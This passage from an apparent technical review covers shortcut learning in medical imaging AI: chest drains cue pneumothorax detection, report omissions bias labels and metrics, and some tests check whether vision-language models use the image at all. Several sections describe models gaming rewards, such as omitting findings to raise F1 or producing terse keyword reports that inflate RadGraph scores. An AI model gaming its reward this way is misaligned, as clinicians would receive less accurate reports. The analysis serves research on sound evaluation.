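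The precision figures matter more, because they may measure the quality of the labels instead of the network. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), an earlier visual check of ChestX-ray14, reports the same figures, 90 and 60 percent, for how often the pneumothorax label was correct. If 40 percent of the "untreated cases" had no visible pneumothorax, that alone would lower the group's AUC.

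If the wrongly labeled images looked like ordinary images without a pneumothorax, the network would rank them above those images half of the time. The AUC would then be $(0.77-0.4\times0.5)/0.6=0.95$ for real untreated cases and $(0.94-0.1\times0.5)/0.9=0.99$ for real treated cases, and the gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.04. But the wrongly labeled images probably looked more suspicious than average. If the network ranked them higher 70 percent of the time, the AUCs would be 0.82 and 0.97, a gap of 0.15.

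Untreated cases may also be harder to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle. A difference in scores between treated and untreated cases therefore can't show by itself how much a model relies on drains.

### Correct reports, incomplete labels

The chest drain problem can arise even when every report is right. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a report on an X-ray that a doctor ordered to check a chest tube. The radiologist recorded a small pneumothorax and the tube, along with some fluid and an enlarged heart, and left out nothing relevant to the pneumothorax.

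The information was lost in the choice of labels. ChestX-ray14 has 14 disease labels and none for devices, so a report like this one would become "pneumothorax" with no record of the tube. CheXpert has a label for support devices, but it also covers pacemakers and other lines. The reports often name the drain. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched MIMIC-CXR reports for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube", trained a drain detector on the results, and ran it on the NIH images, where it closely reproduced the 2020 finding.

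Drains are linked to the pneumothorax label because of who gets an X-ray and when. A patient with a drain may have several more X-rays to check on it, and each adds another image of a treated pneumothorax to the archive. An untreated pneumothorax may appear only once, because doctors act on it.

In the notation used for omissions, this problem can occur even when the mention probability $e(x)$ is 1. The model then learns $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, the true chance of a pneumothorax given everything in the image, including the drain. In the hospital's archive, a pneumothorax is more likely when the image shows a drain. That association doesn't help in an emergency department where the patients don't have drains yet.

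The drain can also keep a model from learning what a collapsed lung looks like. For an image labeled positive, the training penalty $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that label, pushes the model's score up with a strength of $1-p$. If the drain alone brings $p$ to 0.9, the push is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an image with $p = 0.5$. The model then learns little about the edge of the lung from treated cases and has to learn it mostly from the smaller number of untreated ones.

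To fix this problem, developers need to know which patients had a drain. Positive-unlabeled learning would not help, because the reports did include the finding. Expert image labels would not help either, because an expert would also mark the treated patient as having a pneumothorax. The problem is easier to detect than an omission, though. The untreated cases were labeled positive, so the model's misses counted as errors and the radiologist could find them.

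### The same gap in another dataset

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with networks trained on CheXpert. Two data science students marked the drains in the CheXpert test images, and the radiologist from the 2020 study supplied the drain labels for ChestX-ray14. Each test used 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. The table shows AUC for the smallest and largest training sets.

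| Training images | Tested on | With drains | Without drains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | CheXpert | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.104 |
| 24,000 | CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.080 |
| 4,000 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.753 | 0.582 | 0.171 |
| 24,000 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.811 | 0.655 | 0.156 |

Six times as much data improved every score but closed little of the gap. The gap was about twice as large on images from the other hospital.

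None of the images without a pneumothorax showed a drain. A program that detected only drains would therefore have scored 1 in the tests with drains and 0.5 in the tests without. The networks scored between these values, so they had also learned something about the disease. The pneumothorax labels came from reports, and errors in them could also have affected this comparison.

### Vision-language models

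Models that learn from whole reports are trained on the words "chest tube" as well as "pneumothorax", but this does not seem to stop them from detecting the tube instead of the disease. When such a model learns to match images with reports, a visible chest tube helps it pick out the right report, which often mentions both the tube and the pneumothorax.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models of this kind without training them further: MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP. Each model compared an X-ray with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", and the closer match determined the score.

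The measure was an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, $1-\log A/\log \pi$, where $A$ is the ordinary area and $\pi$ is the share of images with a pneumothorax. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher in the group with drains. CXR-CLIP did not score higher, although the paper's abstract says that all six did worse without drains. Its accuracy had little room to fall because it was already inaccurate, with an AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR of only 0.45.

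The drain labels weaken this result. For images with a pneumothorax, the labels came from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, 2023), in which non-experts marked tubes by hand. The project set aside 1,592 images that a radiologist had already annotated to check the non-experts' work. Nobody had marked drains in the images without a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained software to do it.

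That software appears both to miss drains and to report drains that aren't there. By the counts in Pedersen's paper, it found a drain in 10,494 of 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, or 46 percent. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid, but such a high share suggests that the software mistook other tubes for drains. Pedersen and colleagues also closely examined five images and found a drain in three that the software had marked as having none.

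Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 simple classifiers to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network and trained each to detect pneumothorax. The classifier at the last stage had an AUC of 0.840 for images with chest drains and 0.812 for images without, a gap of only 0.028.

This gap is not comparable with the earlier ones because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Almost every image in the drain group should show a drain, so detecting one can't help a model tell which of those patients have a pneumothorax. A harder test would be whether the model ranks an untreated pneumothorax above a healthy lung with a drain.

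The team also measured confidence, meaning how far a classifier's probability was from 0.5. For the first 13 stages, confidence was low for all images. After that it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax, with or without a drain, and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Pedersen and colleagues see this as a sign of a shortcut, because in earlier experiments with artificial marks, models picked up small, local cues in late stages. But a collapsed lung is also a local cue, so a model that had learned to recognize the disease could produce the same curve. Among images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. That suggests the drain has some influence, though this comparison depends on the software's unreliable labels.

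The paper also tested for shortcuts based on the X-ray machine's manufacturer in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. MedCLIP's AUC for an enlarged heart was 0.917 on one manufacturer's images and 0.893 on the other's, and the confidence curves showed no clear shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence rose early in the network, as it does for cues spread across the whole image. But one manufacturer's test images included only four cases, too few to support a conclusion.

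Myronenko and colleagues built NV-Reason-CXR, which writes out its reasoning before it lists the abnormalities. In one case it wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for evidence, cited a chest drain. The developers think the model had learned that the two often occur together. They describe only this case, so the frequency of the error is unknown. A model's later explanation may also not reflect what produced its first answer.

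The training method could encourage the error in two ways. A language model first rewrote about 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports as step-by-step reasoning. In the published sample, the reasoning describes the chest tube before the lungs, as "suggesting a prior procedure to address a condition affecting the right lung". Training on such text teaches the X-ray model to infer disease from treatment. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the X-ray model when its final list of findings matched the labels from the report. This correctness reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a pneumothorax inferred from a drain receives the same reward as one seen at the edge of the lung.

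### Finding device features inside models

The studies above could look for drains because a radiologist had already noticed them. Two methods from 2026 search a model's internal numbers for features that nobody specified in advance.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of about 20,000 common English words. A separate vision-language model scores how well each word fits each image. For each word, the researchers then find the direction in the target model's internal numbers that best tracks it, and calculate how much a small step in that direction would change that model's answer.

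They asked a model to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the most influential words was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires, ECG leads and similar devices. Like the drain, these devices are signs that a doctor already suspected an illness.

In tests on artificial images, the method correctly identified the effect of a misleading feature 92 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a method that used only correlations. For skin photographs, the team confirmed a similar finding by adding purple ink dots, like those dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, and seeing that the model's answer changed. They did not run this kind of test on the X-rays, so the result for "wiring" is still a hypothesis.

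Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, searched RAD-DINO, which learned from X-rays without reports:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal numbers into 12,288 features, of which only 64 are active at a time.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated training images with a pneumothorax from those without.
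3. A language model examined what each feature highlighted and rated from 0 to 10 how clearly it marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. It gave 24 of the features at least 8.
4. In a separate run, it rated whether each feature marked anything that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax. This time 38 features scored at least 8, among them ECG leads, printed text and the borders of the image.

The number of tube features partly reflects the training images, which the team had chosen so that all 576 patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and the 576 others had none.

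This design gives the clearest evidence that drains in the training data cause the failure. The images were divided into four groups by whether they showed a pneumothorax and whether they showed a drain. A simple classifier trained on these images was right for only 33.3 percent of the worst group, while the same kind of classifier trained on balanced groups reached 56.0 percent. Both were tested on the same images, so harder cases or wrong labels in the test can't easily explain the difference. The first classifier was also wrong about most of the worst group, as it would be if it treated a drain as a sign of pneumothorax.

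The size of the effect is less certain. The test had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The training set also had no untreated cases, while real datasets contain some.

### Fixes that researchers have tested

Developers can remove the shortcut from the training data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with chest drains and marked the location of each pneumothorax with a box. Both of its systems reached an AUC above 0.94. The paper did not report a matching system trained on images with drains, so the benefit of excluding them is unclear. Excluding them also discards many confirmed cases. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* trains a system on ordinary labels and on outlines of the detached lung surface, which mark where the evidence is.

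Another option is to label the drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial system trained on 124 findings, including drains, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). Three chest radiologists labeled the test images and could consult each patient's other scans and reports. For ordinary pneumothorax, AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form that pushes the heart and central chest to one side, AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.998 for patients without a drain.

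Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels, noting that the largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that had no label in training. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. Labeling drains doesn't by itself stop a model from using them to predict a pneumothorax, and the study had no comparison system trained without those labels. More accurate test labels could also explain part of the difference from the 2020 result. The test images came from the same population as the training images. The company that sells the system funded the study and employed most of its authors. Still, the result shows that a model can detect untreated cases as well as treated ones.

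Fel and colleagues left the images and labels unchanged and altered the training objective. They added a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{R} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(z,v)^2\right].$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal representation of an image, $v$ is the direction associated with drains, $\nu$ measures how much that direction influences the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can still receive information about drains, but the penalty discourages it from using that information.

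The penalty closed most of the gap to balanced training when it used a direction calculated from drain labels. When it used the features that the language model had picked out, some versions matched or exceeded balanced training, although balanced training itself was only 56 percent accurate on its worst group. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one, perhaps because drains vary in side and position or because other cues also accompanied the disease. The search for these features needed no drain labels, but the researchers still had to know who had a drain in a validation set of 100 patients, because they chose the settings by accuracy on the worst group in that set.

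## Tests that share the omissions of the reports

Developers usually test a model on labels from the same kind of reports it learned from. If radiologists omitted enlarged hearts from the test reports as often as from the training reports, a model that has learned to omit them can outscore one that finds them all.

### When the worse model gets the higher score

In the earlier example, reports mentioned 120 of 200 enlarged hearts: 30 of the 100 in intensive care and 90 of the 100 among outpatients. Suppose model A, which learned from such reports, flags all 100 enlarged hearts among outpatients and none in intensive care. Model B flags all 200. Neither flags any of the other 800 X-rays in the set, which show normal hearts.

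| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and mentioned in the report | 90 | 120 |
| Sensitivity against the reports | 75% | 100% |
| Precision against the reports | 90% | 60% |
| F1 against the reports | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| True sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

Model B loses precision because it found 80 enlarged hearts that no report mentioned, and the test counts them as false alarms. Model A missed 70 of those 80, but the test doesn't count those misses as errors. Model A also has higher accuracy over all 1,000 X-rays, at 96 percent compared with 92 percent for model B.

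AUC can also be higher for a model that has learned the reports' omissions. If model A gives outpatients with an enlarged heart a score of 0.9, those in intensive care 0.3 and normal hearts 0, its AUC against the reports is 0.98. Model B, which gives all 200 enlarged hearts the same high score, gets 0.95. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks B higher here (95 percent, against 87 percent for A), but only because the 80 enlarged hearts missing from the reports are few compared with the 800 normal ones.

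A model's F1 is $2T/(F+M)$, where $F$ is the number of cases it flags, $M$ is the number the reports mention, and $T$ is the number that are both flagged and mentioned. Flagging another group of cases raises F1 only if the reports mention more than $F1/2$ of that group. For model A, this threshold is 41 percent. Radiologists mentioned only 30 percent of the enlarged hearts in intensive care, so flagging them lowers the model's score. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, the report labels included a third of all enlarged hearts, also below the threshold.

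### The same fault in training rewards

When developers use such a score as a training reward, the model learns to do what the test favors. In the earlier reward example, F1 fell from 1 to 0.8 when the model mentioned an enlarged heart that the clinician had left out. It falls by the same amount if only the clinician mentions the heart. Clinicians mention it for 30 percent of the intensive care patients who have one, so the expected rewards for such a patient are:

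- $0.3\times1 + 0.7\times0.8 = 0.86$ if the model mentions the heart
- $0.3\times0.8 + 0.7\times1 = 0.94$ if it doesn't

A model that imitates clinicians perfectly would mention the heart in 30 percent of these reports, while one that maximizes the reward would never mention it. The reward-maximizing model would always mention the heart for outpatients, whose reports mention it 90 percent of the time, so it would behave exactly like model A. Actual training may stop well short of the maximum, and Kobayashi and colleagues found mixed effects on sensitivity when they trained with a reward for agreeing with the report.

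Combining several scores doesn't solve this if they all compare the output with the same report. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* adds a RadGraph reward to its label-based ones. The RadGraph reward averages three scores, which range from a loose match of clinical terms to a strict match of the relations between them. If the clinician didn't mention the heart, a correct statement about it matches nothing under any of the three.

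RadGraph F1 also has its own faults as a reward. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, training with this reward improved only RadGraph F1 and produced very short reports, while rewards based on RadCliQ or on general text similarity improved every metric in the comparison. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that a string of common medical keywords can earn a higher RadGraph F1 than a more useful report in proper sentences.

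Rewards for correct answers can make a model rely less on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes models trained by reinforcement learning to answer medical questions. The model trained with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8 percent, but its answers were the least sensitive to changes in the image.

### Scores for similar wording

Some scores compare only the text of two reports. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases the reports share, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of their words. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, gives examples of how such scores can fail. BLEU, ROUGE and RadGraph F1 were zero for the short but correct answer "Cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck). The answer "Cannot be determined from this image" had a BERTScore of 0.81 to 0.82, about the same as a fully correct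 report.

*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the clinician's style matters. A language model rewrote the reference reports in 12 ways without changing the medical content, for example by shortening the list of normal findings or replacing "heart" and "mediastinum" with "cardiomediastinal". Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that only six pairs could lead to different clinical decisions.

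Rewriting the reference reports changed the ranking of nine report-writing models. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra clearly beat CheXOne under the original references. Under the 12 rewrites, it clearly lost six times, tied four times and won twice. These results use RadCliQ, the default metric of a public leaderboard. In another case, a generated report scored 0.833 on GREEN against the original reference and 0 against a shortened one that a radiologist could have written about the same patient. The most stable metric was CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings.

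Agreement with local style can be worth measuring if a hospital wants reports in that style. Jeong and colleagues recommend testing against several equivalent rewrites of each reference report and publishing how much the scores vary. This would separate style from content, but every rewrite would still leave out whatever the original report left out.

Repetitive reports can also score well, because most X-rays in these datasets are normal and most sentences about them describe normal findings. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, trained a vision-language model on 60,000 chest X-rays, then had it write reports using six methods. Two of the methods look for the most probable text, and the other four choose words partly at random. The table shows the range for each group.

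| | Most probable text | Partly random | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.69–0.76 | – |
| RaTEScore, a score based on medical terms | 0.55 | 0.44–0.54 | – |
| Share of reports that were distinct | 0.3–0.5% | 36–100% | 82% |

The methods with the best scores produced almost the same few reports for everyone, using only 22 to 38 different words. Words such as "mastectomy", which clinicians wrote mainly about women, lost their association with one sex. Parikh and colleagues counted 32 to 35 such words, nearly all of those that had been strongly linked to one sex.

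Random choice restored the vocabulary but created false associations. In the clinicians' reports, "pneumothorax" was about equally common for men and women, but one of the random methods linked it strongly to men. The study counted words without checking whether each report was right about its patient, and no clinician reviewed the lost terms. The varied reports may therefore have scored lower partly because they contained real errors. Still, the experiment shows that a model can get the best similarity score in a comparison while its reports give doctors almost no information about individual patients.

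*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) found the same problem in models that describe CT scans. More than a quarter of one model's reports had exactly the same text. Models whose wording overlapped more with the clinicians' were not more clinically accurate.

*RadRef* (2026) scores reports by comparing them with the findings that software detects in the X-ray, rather than with a clinician's text. When two reports differed in what they omitted, its ranking matched the experts' 70.2 percent of the time. With a different list of medical terms, this fell to 55.7 percent, little better than chance. If the software learned to read X-rays from clinicians' reports, the scores may still share those reports' omissions.

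### Testing whether the answer depends on the image

A model can agree with a report without using the X-ray at all. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions and changed the image while keeping each question the same. They used three kinds of change:

- They swapped in another patient's X-ray, with either the same or the opposite label for the finding in question.
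- They covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, or an equally large region elsewhere.
- They removed the X-ray or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

Two of the systems were language models that received only the question. Another was a simple classifier on top of RAD-DINO, which received only the image. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and how many correct answers changed after each intervention.

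| System | Accuracy | Changed after opposite-label swap | Changed after same-label swap | Changed when marked region was covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2% | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
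| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 40.0% (of 25 answers) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med said yes to every question it answered, whatever the image. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed. The other systems that received images used them, but kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray should have reversed them.

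The text-only MedGemma, which was given no X-rays, beat two of the systems that were. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it was right 91.8 percent of the time, more often than Gemma-4, because it usually answers yes. On the questions that need the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for Gemma-4. A test therefore needs enough cases without each finding to distinguish a model that can detect the finding from one that usually answers yes.

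Passing the swap test doesn't prove that a model recognizes the disease, because the other patient's X-ray also differs in devices, position and other findings, and the model could be responding to those. Covering the marked region is a more specific test, but it also has limits. An X-ray often shows further evidence elsewhere, so a reader can still answer correctly with the region covered. Lotfinia and colleagues found that covering it changed 38.4 percent of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3 percent of another's. The rates for the three vision-language models that used the image were between these two.

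In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to models that write reports. They cover diseased regions in X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and a Spanish dataset, then compare the new report with the one for the original image. They call it a direct shortcut when a model still reports a finding whose evidence is hidden, and a contextual shortcut when it stops reporting a visible finding because another disease is hidden. Among the eight models they tested, those whose reports scored best on the usual measures did not necessarily depend most on the relevant part of the image.

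A black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead used software to fill the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. Their images included chest X-rays, brain scans, breast ultrasound and colonoscopy.

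Nine current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right about 83 to 89 percent of images that showed a lesion. They still reported the lesion in 41 to 62 percent of the 219 images from which it had disappeared. None reported a lesion when the image was plain gray, so the question alone did not lead them to report one.

Some of the erased lesions were still visible. Specialists judged only 20 of 36 sampled erased images to be free of the lesion, but the nine models still reported the lesion 43.3 percent of the time on those 20 (95 percent confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1). A small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images reported only 9.6 percent of the 219 erased lesions. However, on images from new sources that did contain a lesion, it was right only 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

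### Failure on a single diagnosis

An average over many findings can hide a model's failure on one of them. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested open models on 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images. For each of seven findings, 432 images had the finding and 432 didn't. The table shows sensitivity for five of the findings and accuracy over all seven.

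| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |

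HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 pneumothoraces. They gave fluent reasons, such as that the lungs were well expanded. The labels came from reports, and some of the patients already had a chest drain, so Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on images in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Both models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest. A simple classifier could still detect pneumothorax from the models' internal numbers, so the models encoded some of the information, but their answers did not reflect it.

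The overall accuracy of these two models was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so their averages gave some sign of a problem. MedGemma is a better example of how an average can hide poor performance on particular findings. It was the most accurate model overall but missed most pneumothoraces and wrongly reported atelectasis in 68 percent of the images without it. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, the models for emergency patients had a sensitivity of 69.3 to 86.7 percent for an enlarged heart but only 2.4 to 20.2 percent for emphysema.

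Separate results for each finding reveal such failures only if the labels are correct. In the example with 200 enlarged hearts, a table with a row for each finding would still show a sensitivity of 75 percent for model A.

### Panels of radiologists

Image labels avoid the writer's omissions but are expensive, since five readers for the 500 CheXpert test studies means 2,500 readings.

Developers might save money by asking radiologists to check only the X-rays on which the model and the report disagree. For model A, they would check 10 outpatients whose enlarged hearts the reports omitted and 30 intensive care patients whose enlarged hearts the model missed. With the labels corrected, the model would have found 100 of 130 known cases, a sensitivity of 77 percent. The other 70 enlarged hearts would stay hidden because the reports omitted them and the model missed them, so radiologists also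 need to check a random sample of the X-rays on which the two agree.

Radiologists also disagree with each other. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists gave the same answer for 81 percent of 200 X-rays. Of the 200, one was right about 86 percent and the other about 82 percent, while the AI systems scored 50 to 73 percent. On 80 harder cases, agreement between three radiologists was low (kappa 0.27). All 80 images had the finding, so LLaVA-Med got a perfect score by always answering yes.

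A majority vote reduces errors that readers make independently. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection* describes an older comparison in which radiologists found an average of 71 percent of lung nodules (small, round spots that can be early cancer). If each reader independently missed 29 percent, a majority of three would miss 20 percent and a majority of five 15 percent. But some nodules, such as those behind the heart, are hard for everyone to see. If all readers missed the same 29 percent, a larger panel would still miss them. If a model found those nodules, they would be counted as false alarms, just as the omitted hearts are for model B. This is a practical problem, because the best software in that comparison found 89 percent of nodules.

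### CT scans

A CT scan shows the chest in cross-section, so it can reveal nodules that readers of the X-ray overlook. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* reports that researchers in Zurich used CT-based labels to test six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays. The images came from a Japanese database, and 154 of them had a nodule, according to *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*. The most sensitive model, LLaVA-Rad, found 27.3 percent of the nodules. CheXpert Plus found one nodule, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*.

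The researchers did not train the models for this task or adjust the prompts, and they did not test software made to detect nodules. The 71 percent figure for radiologists comes from other X-rays, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Nodules are also small and easy to miss, so it is unclear from this result how much of the failure comes from omissions in the training reports.

Some findings that are clear on CT leave no visible trace on the X-ray, and it would be unfair to expect a model to find them. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a thoracic radiologist and a trainee therefore examined both images and decided whether each CT finding was also visible on the X-ray. This takes more expert time and again relies on human judgment about what an X-ray can show, so readers may wrongly exclude cases where software detects a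 sign that people can't see.

Patients who have a CT also differ from those who don't, because doctors order the scan when they suspect something or can't settle a question with an X-ray. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* included only patients with a chest CT and took the diagnosis from the CT report. Relying on the report is probably safe for a pneumothorax, which radiologists have good reason to mention. It would be much less safe for spinal fractures. In the study described earlier, radiologists left these fractures out of the CT reports of most of the cancer patients who had them. A reference standard based on CT avoids such omissions only if someone checks the scan itself for the finding.

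### Later outcomes

For some diseases, researchers can test a model against the diagnosis that doctors eventually make. Maiter and colleagues (2026) compared seven commercial products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026). The reference was a diagnosis of lung cancer confirmed by a team of specialists. *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* reports that 1.6 percent of the patients had lung cancer, and 1.4 percent had a tumor that was visible on the X-ray in retrospect.

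Under this standard, software can get credit for finding a tumor that the original radiologist overlooked. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that some products found more tumors than the radiologists, often with many more false alarms, and that different products often flagged different patients. A test that took its labels from the radiologists' reports would have counted the additional tumors as errors.

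The main drawbacks are the time and the number of patients required. Among more than 5,000 patients, there were only about 73 visible cancers, too few to compare many subgroups. Researchers also have to follow patients long enough for a missed cancer to be discovered. A patient who moves away or dies of something else may count as healthy.

Outcomes also depend partly on the original report. If a radiologist mentions a suspicious spot, the patient is more likely to have the tests that confirm a cancer. If the report omits the spot, a slow-growing cancer may stay undiagnosed during the study, which would then count a model's correct flag as a false alarm. Many omitted findings have no later event that could serve as a label. A mildly enlarged heart may never lead to a new diagnosis, so testing whether a model can detect one still requires an expert reader or another measurement of the heart.

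## Omissions in everyday image captions, and whether more data helps

People who caption ordinary photographs also leave out much of what the picture shows. Many models learn from billions of such captions, so researchers can use these models to test whether seeing enough text makes up for the omissions. Radiology datasets are too small to settle that question.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things occur and how often people write them down. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text and in the output of Knext, a program that extracts general facts from text. Knext extracted the fact that people can have eyes 934,721 times and the same fact about spleens 1,568 times. In the web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Motorcycles crashed 101,474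 times in the United States in 2006 and planes 83 times, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice argued that speakers cooperate, and that listeners expect them to follow certain maxims. The course handout *Grice's System* lists four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
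- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Later theorists have modified these maxims or replaced them with a single principle of efficient communication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The predictions about captions mostly depend only on the basic idea that people avoid telling others what they don't need to hear.

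Reporting bias covers two kinds of omission. People don't mention that a man has two legs, because the listener expects it. They also seldom mention a scratch on his arm, which is less expected, because it doesn't matter. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that reporting bias varies by genre, so captions and medical reports may omit different things.

### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack:

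- **Spatial relations.** People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog". The longer caption gives the position an importance it doesn't have, and it is unclear whose left it means.
- **Counts.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and few readers need the number.
- **Negation.** There is no reason to write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog.
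- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will fall afterwards. In other pictures, the writer doesn't know what happened next.

They then searched the training data of three families of open models. OpenCLIP learned by matching images with captions from LAION, which are text that website owners had attached to their images. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, which write answers to questions about images, learned from smaller, more carefully prepared datasets. They also searched COCO, a set of captions written by paid annotators.

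The keywords for spatial relations were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers checked 100 matches of each kind by hand and reduced the totals accordingly. The table shows the estimated share of texts that really contain each kind of information.

| Data | Spatial | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
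| LAION (2 billion images) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent of LAION captions. The estimates are rough, and the short keyword list misses phrases such as "next to" and "behind".

Even 0.1 percent of two billion is about two million captions, but Kamath and colleagues give two reasons why that may not be enough to teach a model what "left of" means. First, black shoes and a black horse have a similar color, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so one example of "before" teaches little about the next. Second, a model that matches images with captions can often ignore the rare words. It can pair "a dog left of a bicycle" with the right photograph by recognizing the dog and the bicycle, unless another caption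 in the batch describes the same objects the other way round.

### Tests of the four skills

The researchers adapted four existing benchmarks:

- **Spatial:** 412 photographs of two household objects. The model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- **Counting:** 507 images with two to ten objects of one kind.
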